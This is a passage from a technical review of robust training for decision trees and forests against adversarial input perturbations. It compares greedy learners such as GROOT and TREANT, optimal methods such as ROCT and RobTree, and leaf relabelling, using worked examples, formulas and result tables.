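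Cost-complexity pruning would remove the wrong splits from this tree. The two splits on x₁ correct no mistakes on unaltered points, so if the pruning criterion uses the error rate, any small positive penalty on tree size removes them and keeps the fragile split.

The rescue worked because the safe split appeared on both sides of the fragile one. A point that can cross the top threshold may end up in either half, so both halves need the safe split. If the top k levels of a tree are all fragile, the safe split may be needed in as many as 2ᵏ branches. Three fragile levels can require eight copies, and a tree of depth 5 has only two levels left for them. A deeper tree has more room, but CART will not necessarily use it. On the five points, CART stops after one split because both leaves are pure, so raising the depth limit would not make it test x₁.

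Random forests are a harder test of the argument, because Vos and Verwer grew 100 trees per forest with no depth limit. On seven of the ten datasets, ordinary forests with relabelling had a higher adversarial accuracy than GROOT forests without it. On three of these (Parkinsons, Qsar-biodegradation and Wine), the relabelled forests scored almost the same with and without an attacker and probably predicted one class nearly everywhere, so their lead is not evidence of good splits. The lead is more convincing on the other four, such as Breast-cancer-diagnostic, where the relabelled ordinary forests scored 84.2% and the GROOT forests 80.5%.

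But on Qsar-biodegradation, even ordinary forests of 100 full-size trees only matched the majority-class share after relabelling, whereas GROOT forests reached 78.1% after the same relabelling. The labels are guaranteed to be optimal only for single trees, so a better way of relabelling a whole forest might recover part of that difference.

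## How does robust training choose its splits?

GROOT grows a tree one split at a time, as CART does, but it scores each candidate split as though an attacker had moved the nearby points into the worst possible arrangement. Other robust learners start from the same idea but differ in how they compute the worst arrangement and whether they can revise an early split after adding later ones.

All of them aim at a min-max problem that Madry and colleagues had set out for neural networks:

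$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model (for a tree, its splits and leaf labels), D is the distribution of the data, L is the loss, and δ is the attacker's change, which must lie in the allowed set S. The attacker picks the most damaging δ for each point, and the learner looks for the model with the lowest loss under those changes. With a neural network, the learner can attack the current network and then adjust its weights slightly to resist the attack. This method does not carry over to trees because their predictions jump when a threshold passes a point, leaving no gradient to guide the adjustment.

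### Scoring a split after the attack

The robust splitting method of Chen and colleagues replaces a split's usual score with the worst score an attacker can force on it. The attacker can move a point across the threshold only if the point's value on the tested feature is within ε of the threshold. If there are k such points, the attacker can divide them between the two sides in 2ᵏ ways. An exact calculation would have to search these arrangements for every candidate threshold at every node, so Chen and colleagues judged it intractable in general and used approximations.

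For a single classification tree, the worst case can be found without checking all 2ᵏ arrangements, because Gini impurity and entropy depend only on how many points of each class end up on each side. With ten movable points in each class, there are about a million arrangements but only 11 × 11 = 121 different counts. A split is informative when it sends a large share of one class left and a small share of the other, so Chen and colleagues show that the attacker should move points to bring the two shares together. Their algorithm looks for the arrangement with the closest shares, and its running time per split grows with the square of the number of points.

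In gradient boosting, each point has its own weight in the score, so counting points is not enough. Robust training therefore checks only four arrangements: no points move, all movable points go left, all go right, or all swap sides. It uses the worst of the four scores to approximate the true worst case.

The shortcut also works with Gini impurity, and it happens to be exact for the split x₂ ≤ 0.5 in the five-point example. With ε = 0.1, the four arrangements give impurities of 0, 0.48, 0.4 and 0.267. The worst, 0.48, equals the impurity before any split, so the attacker can prevent this split from reducing impurity at all.

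The shortcut can also miss the worst case. Suppose a split puts six points of class 0 on the left and six of class 1 on the right, and the attacker can move up to four of each across. Of the four arrangements the shortcut checks, the worst is the one where all eight movable points switch sides, which gives an impurity of 0.444. But the attacker could instead move three of each class, leaving three points of each class on both sides and an impurity of 0.5. The shortcut would therefore count the split as reducing impurity, when in the worst case it doesn't reduce it at all.

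Chen and colleagues tested their single trees on three small datasets. The average distance to the nearest wrong prediction rose from 0.173 to 0.463 on breast cancer data, from 0.096 to 0.358 on Ionosphere, and from 0.060 to 0.203 on Diabetes. Regular accuracy rose on the first two, perhaps because thresholds placed where data are sparse also resist random noise. On Diabetes it fell from 74.7% to 68.8%, not far above the 65% that a tree would score by always predicting the larger class. As with adversarial pruning, part of the gain in distance on Diabetes may come from predicting that class more often.

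### Attack rules in TREANT

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) object in *TREANT* to the four-case shortcut because an attacker who knows about it can use an arrangement outside the four. They also point out that scoring splits one by one gives no guarantee for the finished tree, since the attacker sees all the splits before choosing an attack.

TREANT describes the attacker with a set of rules. Each rule names a feature, the range of values to which it applies, how far the attacker may change the value, and the cost of the change. The attacker also has a total budget for these costs. For a loan application, one rule might allow an applicant with an income below 40,000 to overstate it by up to 5,000 at a cost of 1, with no rule for understating it. An applicant with a budget of 2 could use the rule twice. These rules are closer to how fraud works than a single radius, which allows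 every feature to change by the same amount in either direction.

The learner then directly minimises a loss under attack, whereas the others use a measure of impurity. It also passes constraints down the tree to rule out later splits that would give the attacker a better option than the one already counted. Calzavara and colleagues call this attack invariance. It addresses the objection about the finished tree, though the learner still chooses each split greedily.

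TREANT is slow to train because it works out all possible attacks in advance and runs a numerical solver for the loss. In Vos's experiments, it had not finished training on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, after 24 hours.

### GROOT's worst-case impurity

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search for the worst arrangement with a formula. They called the algorithm GROOT, short for "Growing RObust Trees".

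For a given threshold, let l₀ and l₁ be the numbers of points of each class that are certain to stay on the left, r₀ and r₁ the numbers certain to stay on the right, and i₀ and i₁ the numbers that can cross. The attacker decides how many of the movable points end up on the left, m₀ from class 0 and m₁ from class 1. The left side then holds L₀ = l₀ + m₀ and L₁ = l₁ + m₁ points, and the right side holds the others, R₀ and R₁. With two classes and n points in total, the weighted Gini impurity simplifies to

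$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{L_0 L_1}{L_0+L_1} + \frac{R_0 R_1}{R_0+R_1}\right)$$

The attacker wants this as large as possible. Vos and Verwer prove that it is concave in m₀ and m₁, so it has no separate peaks where a search could get stuck. Setting the slopes to zero gives a line of solutions:

$$m_0 = \frac{N_0}{N_1}\,(l_1 + m_1) - l_0$$

Here N₀ and N₁ are the total numbers of points in each class. The formula is equivalent to

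$$\frac{L_0}{L_0+R_0} = \frac{L_1}{L_1+R_1}$$

Impurity after the split is highest when the same share of each class goes left, the condition that Chen and colleagues approach by search. Both sides then have the same mix of classes as the whole set, so the split gives no information about the class. If the attacker can move enough points to reach this condition, the worst-case impurity equals the impurity before the split. Otherwise, the attacker gets as close as the movable points allow.

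Here are CART's five candidates again, with ε = 0.1:

| Split | Points that can cross | Impurity without attack | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.2 | b | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | none | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.8 | c, e | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.39 | a, b, c | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 | a, b, d, e | 0 | 0.480 |

The split that CART ranks first ties for last under robust training's score, and x₁ ≤ 0.5 scores best. Applying the same score to the points on the right produces the fully robust tree with two splits.

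GROOT takes the place on the line nearest to the original arrangement, so that as few points as possible move, and rounds it because points come in whole numbers. For x₂ ≤ 0.5, the original arrangement has m₀ = 2 and m₁ = 0. The nearest place on the line is about m₀ = 1.08 and m₁ = 1.38, which rounds to one point of each class. That gives an impurity of 0.467 instead of the exact 0.48, so rounding can slightly understate the damage, though it doesn't change the choice of split here.

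GROOT tries each point's value and both ends of its range as thresholds, which gives up to three candidates per point. CART's midpoints are not enough, because the set of points that can cross the threshold also changes at the ends of these ranges. For example, with ε = 0.1, a point at 0.4 starts or stops being able to cross when the threshold passes 0.3 or 0.5. The formula takes the same short time to compute for each candidate, and sorting the values takes most of the time. Training time grows with n log n, as for an ordinary tree.

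The user can set different limits for each feature and direction, or let only one class move. In fraud detection, for example, honest customers have no reason to disguise themselves as fraudsters. The 2020 version also has a parameter for the share of malicious points that move, on the grounds that only some attackers will adapt.

### How the greedy learners compare

Vos ranked ten methods by adversarial accuracy on 13 datasets, with single trees limited to depth 4. GROOT trees had a mean rank of 1.8, TREANT trees 2.7, trees with the four-case shortcut 5.1 and ordinary trees 7.9. On average, GROOT's adversarial accuracy was only about 1% above TREANT's, but GROOT trained a thousand to a million times faster. GROOT forests had a mean rank of 1.5, barely ahead of single GROOT trees, so combining trees, which usually raises regular accuracy, did little to raise adversarial accuracy.

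Gerlach and colleagues compared ensembles independently on six datasets, tuning the training radius for each method. The table shows median adversarial accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest with four-case shortcut | Boosting with four-case shortcut | Provably robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84% | 84% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| CIS Fraud | 10% | 76% | 73% | 41% | 78% |
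| German credit | 70% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Ionosphere | 83% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| MS Malware | 41% | 58% | 57% | 46% | 60% |
| Wine (178 samples) | 86% | 86% | 88% | 87% | 83% |

Robust training mattered a lot on CIS Fraud and MS Malware, somewhat on Ionosphere, and hardly at all on the other three datasets. Gerlach and colleagues also tuned the ordinary forests for robustness, which may partly explain these results. They do not know why the four-case shortcut came close to GROOT in forests but did much worse in boosting on the two hardest datasets.

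Andriushchenko and Hein's provably robust boosting beat GROOT by 1 to 3 points on four of the six datasets but did worse on Ionosphere and Wine. It took 2,823 seconds to train on CIS Fraud, compared with 2.5 for GROOT. However, checking a GROOT forest's robustness took 10 to 100 times longer than training the forest, so training time alone understates how long GROOT takes.

### When a point can go both ways

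After choosing a split, a greedy learner must divide the points between the two branches, including those the attacker could send either way. GROOT puts m₀ and m₁ of the movable points on the left and the others on the right, keeping as many as it can on their original side. It chooses at random which ones to move, because always moving those nearest the threshold might leave a branch with an unrepresentative sample. As a result, two runs on the same data can produce different trees. TREANT instead sends each movable point to the side where its loss is currently greater.

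GROOT places each training point in only one branch of a split and grows the other branch without it. Suppose a tree first splits on x₁ ≤ 0.5, ε is 0.1, and a class 0 point at (0.55, 0.10) stays on the right. A second split on the right, x₂ ≤ 0.5, puts the point in a leaf that predicts class 0. On the left, the leaf below x₂ = 0.5 contains only class 1 points and predicts class 1. An attacker can lower the point's x₁ by 0.05 to move it into that leaf, where it is misclassified. GROOT still counts the point as safe because it never evaluated the point in the left branch.

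The arrangement that does the most harm at one split can be far from the attacker's best choice against the whole tree. The worst-case impurity is exact for a single split, apart from rounding, but this guarantees nothing about a tree built from such splits. In the 2020 tests with ε = 0.1, GROOT trees reached an adversarial accuracy of 43.2% on the sonar data and TREANT trees reached 50.0%, both below the roughly 53% that always predicting the larger class would have scored. Overfitting probably contributed too, since the data has only 208 recordings for 60 features.

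### A pattern that greedy learners cannot see

Greedy splitting causes problems even when no point can cross a threshold. Suppose the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) belong to class 0, and (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) belong to class 1. A point is in class 1 when exactly one of its two features is high. This is the XOR pattern, the two-feature case of the cube that Moshkovitz and colleagues used to show that some separated data need large trees.

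A tree that splits on x₁ ≤ 0.5 and then on x₂ ≤ 0.5 on both sides classifies all four points correctly, with a margin of 0.3. But the first split leaves one point of each class on each side, so its impurity is 0.5, the same as before the split. No other split has a better worst-case score. The benefit appears only at the second level, and a greedy learner evaluates only one split at a time.

With four points, a learner that split on x₁ ≤ 0.5 anyway would find the right tree at the next step. This is harder with larger samples, because chance imbalances can make a badly placed threshold score slightly better than the useful one. Vos and Verwer trained GROOT and TREANT on an XOR-shaped dataset with ε = 0.1, and neither found a good tree. CART has the same weakness, so the example is evidence against greedy learning in general and gives no reason to prefer pruning.

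### Optimising the whole tree at once

Vos and Verwer's ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees) chooses all splits and leaf labels together. This is a min-max problem because each candidate tree has its own attack problem. For trees, that inner problem is almost trivial to solve, so it adds less difficulty to finding an optimal tree than it might seem.

As in the exact check of a single tree, the attacker succeeds exactly when at least one reachable leaf has the wrong label. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the learner's problem becomes

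$$\min_{\text{tree}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \bigvee_{t \,\in\, \text{reach}(i)} c_t \neq y_i \,\Big]$$

where reach(i) is the set of leaves that point i can reach, c_t is the label of leaf t, y_i is the point's true label, and ∨ means "or". The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true. There is no maximum left, only a count of errors to minimise.

To hand this to a general-purpose solver, ROCT fixes the depth and describes the tree with variables: a feature and a threshold for every split, a label for every leaf, and an error variable for every point. Two further yes-or-no variables per point and split record whether the point can go left and whether it can go right. Three rules connect them:

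1. If a point's value minus ε is at or below the threshold, the point can go left.
2. If its value plus ε is above the threshold, the point can go right.
3. If a point can follow the whole path to a leaf with the wrong label, its error variable is 1.

The rules can force a variable to be 1 but never 0. The solver minimises errors, and setting a variable to 1 unnecessarily never reduces them. For the five points, CART's tree has four errors under these rules and the fully robust tree has none.

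Vos and Verwer tried two families of solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) works with logical statements and tries to satisfy as many of the optional ones as possible. Here, each optional statement is that a particular point is not misclassified. They also started some of the MILP versions from GROOT's tree, so the solver only had to improve on it.

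### What optimal search gained

The main test used eight datasets, with three attack radii for each taken from the curves of the limit for every classifier. Each method had up to 30 minutes per training run, and cross-validation set its tree depth.

| Method | Mean adversarial accuracy on test data | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 38.8% | 8.9 |
| TREANT | 69.2% | 5.2 |
| ROCT, MILP from scratch | 72.0% | 2.9 |
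| GROOT | 72.6% | 2.4 |
| ROCT, best MaxSAT version | 72.9% | 2.1 |
| ROCT, MILP starting from GROOT's tree | 73.5% | 1.6 |

Always predicting the majority class would score about 66% on average. Robust training scored nearly 7 percentage points higher, and the best optimal method added less than 1 point more. TREANT scored lower partly because it often ran out of time, and Vos and Verwer then substituted a constant prediction. MILP from scratch did worse than GROOT, so the time limit lowered its score by more than global search raised it.

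The best ROCT version's advantage looks even smaller in the individual results. It beat GROOT in six of the 24 cases, lost in three and tied in 15. Its largest win, on Cylinder-bands at ε = 0.28, was 10.7 percentage points, or six of about 56 test samples. On Diabetes, both methods scored 64.9% at all three radii, the same as a constant prediction would. Some other ties may have occurred because the solver started from GROOT's tree and found nothing better.

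Near-equal scores on test data mean only that these datasets seldom contain anything like the XOR failure, which could still matter on other data. The experiment could also understate what optimal trees can do, because the solver often stopped before finishing. Vos and Verwer could prove trees optimal up to depth 2 on most datasets and up to depth 4 on some. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of points and roughly doubles with each level of depth, and solving time can grow exponentially with problem size. Vos and Verwer expect ROCT to help mainly on datasets with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

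### Faster search since ROCT

*The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, replaces the general-purpose solver with a search designed for robust trees. The algorithm, RobTree, solves the same problem as ROCT but is limited to trees of depth 2.

Part of the speed comes from a theorem that halves the number of thresholds. ROCT considers both ends of each point's range, but the upper ends are enough. To see why, take any threshold in an optimal tree and find the points that are safely on its left. Now lower the threshold to the highest value that any of them can reach. Those points stay safely on the left. No point on the right gains the ability to cross, because the threshold has moved away from it, and some points that could cross before may now be safely on the right. The tree cannot have become worse. (If no point is safely on the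 left, one can lower the threshold until every point goes right.)

RobTree also discards whole groups of trees once it can show that none of them beats the best tree found so far. For example, moving a threshold up to the next candidate can remove at most one error, so if a tree has ten more errors than the current best, the search can skip the next several thresholds.

A standard shortcut for training ordinary optimal trees is to find the best left and right branches separately and add up their errors. This works because each point goes to only one side of the top split. It fails in robust training because an attacker may be able to move a point into either branch. Such a point counts as one error even if both branches misclassify it, so the best left branch depends on the right branch.

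On the same eight datasets and 24 cases, RobTree always found a depth-2 tree and proved it optimal in under 12 minutes. With a 30-minute limit, the MaxSAT version of ROCT ran out of time in six cases, and the MILP version that starts from GROOT's tree did so in 21. On Banknote-authentication at ε = 0.07, RobTree took 2 seconds and the MaxSAT version took 456. A simpler exhaustive search from the same thesis, which uses the reduced set of thresholds but fewer of the other shortcuts, was often as fast as RobTree.

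The trees improved much less than the running times. Mean adversarial accuracy on the training data was 73.3% for both RobTree and MaxSAT, because MaxSAT had already found an optimal tree in 21 cases, even when it could not prove that the tree was optimal. GROOT averaged 70.9%.

Other work has changed the greedy score or the attacker. Demirören lists FPRDT, published by Guo, Teng and colleagues in 2022, as another greedy learner whose running time grows as n log n, like GROOT's. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues used MILP to train trees for data that shift through noise or random changes, with no attacker picking the worst change for each point. A tree that is optimal for that problem may still be easy to attack, since a random shift rarely pushes every vulnerable point across a threshold.

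## Which holds up better as trees grow deeper?

At depth 5, GROOT trees are slightly more robust on average than ordinary trees with relabelled leaves. In forests of fully grown trees, relabelled ordinary trees are more robust. Depth could explain the reversal. Each further split adds a threshold that an attacker can cross and a chance for GROOT to put attacked points in the wrong branch, but it also adds leaves to relabel. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no published experiment appears to compare pruning with robust training over a range of depths.

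### More splits, more thresholds

An attacker can move a point out of its leaf by pushing it across any one threshold on its path. Suppose every split on the path tests a different feature, the features are independent and evenly spread, and the thresholds lie near the middle. The chance that a point cannot leave its leaf after d splits is then

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^d$$

With ε = 0.05, this is 59% at depth 5, 35% at depth 10 and 12% at depth 20. Real trees should do better, because CART puts its thresholds in gaps between points. Moving a point to another leaf is also harmless if that leaf predicts the same class. But in a fully grown tree, two leaves directly below the same split always predict different classes, because CART doesn't split a set that is already pure.

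Depth can affect trees differently, as two earlier examples show. One is the eight-point example with a noisy point at 0.25 and ε = 0.05, and the other is the five points a to e with ε = 0.1. The table gives adversarial accuracy on the training points.

| Depth limit | Eight points, ordinary | Eight points, relabelled | Five points, ordinary | Five points, relabelled | Five points, GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
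| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 20% | 60% | 100% |

On the eight points, the ordinary tree does well until the third level, where CART gives the noisy point at 0.25 its own narrow leaf. That leaf raises regular accuracy to 100% but lowers adversarial accuracy by 25 percentage points. Relabelling removes the leaf. Adversarial pruning with r = 0.05 deletes the noisy point before training, so CART stops after one split and accuracy stays at 87.5% whatever the depth limit.

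On the five points, CART also stops after one split, though it chooses the wrong one. Raising the depth limit therefore doesn't change the ordinary tree or its relabelled version, and adversarial pruning deletes no points here. GROOT reaches 100% only with a second level. So depth can hurt an ordinary tree by adding fragile leaves, but a robust learner may need it to make up for the fragile splits it avoids.

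### Relabelling never loses training accuracy

Relabelling has a guarantee that neither CART nor GROOT has. Let A*(T) be the highest adversarial accuracy on the training data that any labelling of tree T's leaves can reach. Now turn one leaf t into a split with two leaves, t₁ and t₂, and call the larger tree T′. Then

$$A^*(T') \ge A^*(T)$$

To prove this, take the best labelling of T and give both t₁ and t₂ the label that t had. The two trees make the same prediction for every input, so the attacker succeeds on the same points. The best labelling of T′ is at least as good as this one.

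The matching formula leads to the same conclusion. Relabelling links two training points with different labels if they can reach the same leaf. Any point that can reach t₁ or t₂ could already reach t, so the new split adds no links. It removes a link if the two points shared only t and now share neither t₁ nor t₂. The largest matching therefore cannot grow, so the best score cannot fall.

One can repeat the argument for every split. Starting from a tree with no splits, T₀, and adding one at a time gives

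$$\text{majority share} = A^*(T_0) \le A^*(T_1) \le A^*(T_2) \le \dots \le \text{limit for every classifier}$$

CART grows its trees in this nested way. Raising the depth limit from 5 to 6 keeps the first five levels and adds a sixth, unless CART breaks a tie differently. The extra depth can help relabelling, as in the 14-point example. CART's first split there is fragile at ε = 0.1, so at depth 1 relabelling can only make the tree predict one class everywhere, which scores 50%. At depth 2 the tree also has the safe splits and scores 71% after relabelling. Without relabelling, it scores zero at both depths.

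The proof does not depend on how the learner chose the splits, so it also covers a GROOT tree whose leaves someone relabels, but not one that keeps the labels GROOT assigned.

It also doesn't show how well a tree will classify new data. Suppose a fair coin toss decides every label, and there are so many features that any two training points with different labels are more than 2ε apart on at least one of them. With suitable splits, a deep enough tree can classify all the training points correctly under attack, but its expected accuracy on new points is 50% even without an attacker.

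The guarantee also does not extend to forests. Suppose three trees vote on three points, and each tree is robust on two of them. The majority vote is robust on all three points if each tree fails on a different one, but it may be robust on only two if all the trees fail on the same one. Further splits could move all the failures onto one point, and so make the forest less robust, without lowering any single tree's score.

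### What experiments with ordinary ensembles show

In the most recent depth sweep, by Gerlach and colleagues, the radius needed to make about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions wrong tended to shrink as the trees grew deeper. They limited the trees to depths of 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9 and built forests of 5 to 125 trees.

The trend appeared on Adult, German credit and CIS Fraud, but not on Ionosphere. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that small trees can already learn enough from Ionosphere's 351 samples, so further splits add little. The number of trees had little or no effect once a forest had enough of them. To estimate the radius with less computation, they therefore advise using fewer trees but keeping the depth close to that of the final model.

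For tuned forests, the average radius ranged from 0.06 on German credit to 0.00015 on CIS Fraud, where changing each feature by less than 0.02% of its range was enough, on average, to change the prediction. Part of the trend with depth may arise because shallow forests have learned little and predict the larger class for nearly every input, which makes them hard to fool. The sweep didn't include pruned, relabelled or robustly trained forests.

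An appendix by Andriushchenko and Hein compares ordinary and robust boosted ensembles of trees with depths of 2, 4 and 8 on eight two-class problems, five of which use images. Their robust method, provably robust boosting, includes its own pruning step. The table gives adversarial accuracy, converted from their error rates under attack.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary, depth 2 | Ordinary, depth 4 | Ordinary, depth 8 | Robust, depth 2 | Robust, depth 4 | Robust, depth 8 |
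|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 89.8% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 16.9% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 63.0% | 58.4% | 51.0% | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Fashion images, shoes | 0.1 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
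| Traffic signs, 100-rw | 0.031 | 86.6% | 94.0% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 95.3% | 89.4% |
| Traffic signs, 30-70 | 0.031 | 70.6% | 68.6% | 60.0% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 78.9% |

Between depths 2 and 8, the ordinary ensembles became more fragile on six of the eight datasets, and on the other two they hardly withstood attack at any depth. The robust ensembles improved on seven. Most of their gain came between depths 2 and 4. Increasing the depth from 4 to 8 helped on three datasets, hurt on four and made no difference on Diabetes. On two ten-class image datasets, Andriushchenko and Hein found that robust trees kept improving up to depth 30.

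Depth affected ordinary models most on the Diabetes dataset. Their regular accuracy stayed between 77% and 78% at all three depths, so a normal test would not have revealed the loss of robustness. At depth 8, the robust ensembles did far better than the ordinary ones, but they scored 64.3%, about the same as a constant prediction would.

Andriushchenko and Hein chose the number of trees separately for each model on validation data, so their comparison does not isolate depth. For Diabetes, the ordinary ensembles had 20, 18 and 27 trees, and the robust ones had 20, 9 and 2. A third method in the same appendix adds attacked copies of the training points at each round of boosting. Its Diabetes results come closer to isolating depth, because the selected models had one tree at both depth 4 and depth 8. A first tree has no earlier trees to attack, so these two are probably close to ordinary trees.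 Their adversarial accuracy was 53.2% at depth 4 and 22.1% at depth 8.

Chen and colleagues tested whether keeping ordinary trees shallow is enough to make them robust, using boosted ensembles with different depths and numbers of trees on handwritten digits. The ordinary models were much less robust than robustly trained ones at every depth tested, and in small ensembles, shallower trees also had much lower regular accuracy. The five-point example is similar, since its very first split is fragile. The experiment is only indirect evidence about pruning, because a depth limit cuts every branch at the same level, while relabelling removes only the splits that hurt.

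On some datasets, Chen and colleagues had to make the robust trees deeper than the ordinary ones to get comparable regular accuracy. To tell the digits 2 and 6 apart, they used a depth of 6 instead of 4. If robust training needs extra depth, any weakness it has in deep trees matters more.

### How far GROOT falls behind the best trees

*Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* motivates its method by claiming that greedy robust learners do well on shallow trees but worse on deeper ones. This is plausible, because later splits and leaf labels depend on where GROOT placed the attacked points earlier. The paper illustrates the problem with a drawing of a small tree but does not measure it at different depths.

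An earlier experiment by Vos and Verwer measured GROOT at depths 1 to 5. They gave the MaxSAT version of ROCT two hours to find the best tree it could for each of eight datasets, then divided GROOT's adversarial accuracy on the training data by that of ROCT's tree. In most cases GROOT was within 5% of ROCT's tree. All but one of the ratios were at least 0.92, and the lowest was about 0.87. If ROCT's tree scores 80%, a ratio of 0.95 means that GROOT scores 76%.

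This counts against a rapid decline, at least up to depth 5. But the ratios are less reliable for deeper trees, because the solver could not prove its tree optimal beyond depth 2 for many of the datasets. If a better tree exists, GROOT's true ratio is lower than the reported one. The solver's task also gets harder with each level, so its results may fall further short of the optimum and hide a decline in GROOT's results.

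There is a limit to how well any classifier can do on the training data. When the solver's tree reaches it, no deeper tree can do better on that data. Where trees of depth 1 or 2 already come close to the limit, a greedy learner can do well at depth 5 simply because there is little left to gain.

The two findings are compatible if GROOT's problems become serious only in trees much deeper than 5. Vos includes both findings in his dissertation. The forests in the relabelling experiments contain much deeper trees. The ordinary forest for Wine, for example, had about 865 leaves per tree, and a tree of that size must have at least one path with 10 or more splits.

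There is also weak evidence of a problem at depth 4. In Vos and Verwer's original GROOT tests, TREANT beat GROOT on four of 14 datasets, by 0.5 to 6.8 points. They suggested that TREANT's attack invariance may keep deeper trees from becoming less robust, but they did not vary the depth to test this. GROOT beat TREANT on nine of the other ten datasets.

### Relabelled ordinary trees against GROOT

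*Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* comes closest to a direct comparison, with results for depth-5 trees and for forests with no depth limit. The table compares relabelled ordinary models with GROOT models that keep their original labels.

| Dataset | Relabelled ordinary tree | GROOT tree | Relabelled ordinary forest | GROOT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-authentication | 82.3% | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
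| Breast-cancer | 90.3% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Breast-cancer-diagnostic | 81.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| Connectionist-bench-sonar | 57.3% | 60.1% | 58.2% | 51.0% |
| Ionosphere | 79.2% | 89.2% | 87.2% | 90.3% |
| Parkinsons | 75.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.8% |
| Diabetes | 71.2% | 67.7% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| Qsar-biodegradation | 66.1% | 70.4% | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Spectf-heart | 84.0% | 83.1% | 89.7% | 88.8% |
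| Wine | 61.0% | 61.8% | 48.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean adversarial accuracy | 74.8% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 73.7% |

GROOT leads on six of the ten datasets with single trees, and relabelling leads on seven with forests. On average, GROOT leads by 1.3 points with single trees, and relabelling leads by 2.3 points with forests.

GROOT's average falls from 76.1% with single trees to 73.7% with forests, but nearly all of that drop comes from the small test sample of Wine, where both forests score far below the 63% that a constant prediction would get. On the other nine datasets, GROOT averages 77.7% with single trees and 77.6% with forests, while relabelled ordinary models rise from 76.4% to 79.0% and overtake GROOT.

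The relabelled forests probably make nearly constant predictions on Parkinsons, Qsar-biodegradation and Wine. Without those three datasets, the reversal remains but is small. On the other seven, GROOT leads by 1.3 points with single trees, and relabelling leads by 1.4 points with forests.

Differences of this size could easily be noise, since many individual scores vary by 3 points or more between test rounds. Going from trees to forests improved relabelling's results relative to GROOT's on six datasets, worsened them on three, and made no difference on Spectf-heart. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

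Even if the reversal is real, depth may not be the cause. A forest also differs from a single tree in other ways:

- **Voting.** An attacker has to mislead many trees at once. Gerlach and colleagues found that the number of trees mattered little for ordinary forests, but their smallest forest had five trees, so they did not measure the step from one tree to several.
- **Random features.** If the random subset of features at a split contains no safe one, GROOT has to choose a fragile split or stop. Relabelling can neutralise some fragile splits afterwards.
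- **Resampling.** Training each tree on a different sample may affect the two methods differently.

Relabelled boosted ensembles also averaged 75.0%, ahead of the GROOT forests, with trees of depth 5 or less. Ordinary models can therefore outperform GROOT forests after relabelling, even when their trees are shallow.

The best support for the depth explanation comes from relabelling GROOT's own models, which raises their average by 1.6 points for single trees and 6.2 points for forests. Relabelling does not change the splits, so GROOT's original labels must have been further from the best ones in the forests than in the single trees. This is expected if misplaced points accumulate with depth, although voting and random features could also contribute to the difference.

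Adversarial pruning barely changed the mean score of either the depth-5 trees or the full forests, so depth had no clear effect on how well pruning worked in these results.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would use single trees, so that voting and random features play no part, and would change only the depth:

1. For each dataset, take several attack radii from the curve of the limit for every classifier, so that an attack has an effect but a constant prediction is not already the best answer.
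2. Grow three kinds of tree until they stop by themselves: CART on all the training data, CART on data pruned at several radii, and GROOT.
3. Cut every tree back to depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. Score each version on training and test data, with its original labels and after relabelling.
4. Report regular accuracy, the majority share and the number of leaves as well. Two trees of equal depth can differ greatly in size, and a constant prediction can look robust.

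The training scores would show whether and where GROOT goes wrong. If its original labels fall further behind the best labels for the same splits as the trees grow deeper, misplaced points are spoiling the labels, and relabelling is enough to fix them. If GROOT's splits also fall behind CART's when both trees have their best labels, the misplaced points are leading GROOT to choose worse splits, which relabelling cannot fix. The test scores would show whether relabelled ordinary trees ever overtake GROOT on new data, and at what depth.

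A second round of experiments could keep the depth fixed and increase the number of trees from one to 100, with and without random features, to measure how much of the reversal comes from using a forest.

The first round would need little computing power, since exact checks and relabelling are fast for single trees. All the experiments in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* took about a day on a laptop, or about two hours without the robustness checks on Wine and one slow method for choosing splits.

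## What does combining robust splits with relabelling gain, and what does it cost?

On Qsar-biodegradation, GROOT forests score 64.8% under attack and relabelled ordinary forests score 66.3%. Neither beats always predicting the majority class. Relabelling the GROOT forests raises their score to 78.1%. The two methods complement each other because GROOT chooses splits that are hard to exploit, and relabelling corrects the leaf predictions that GROOT gets wrong.

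### How relabelling corrects a GROOT tree

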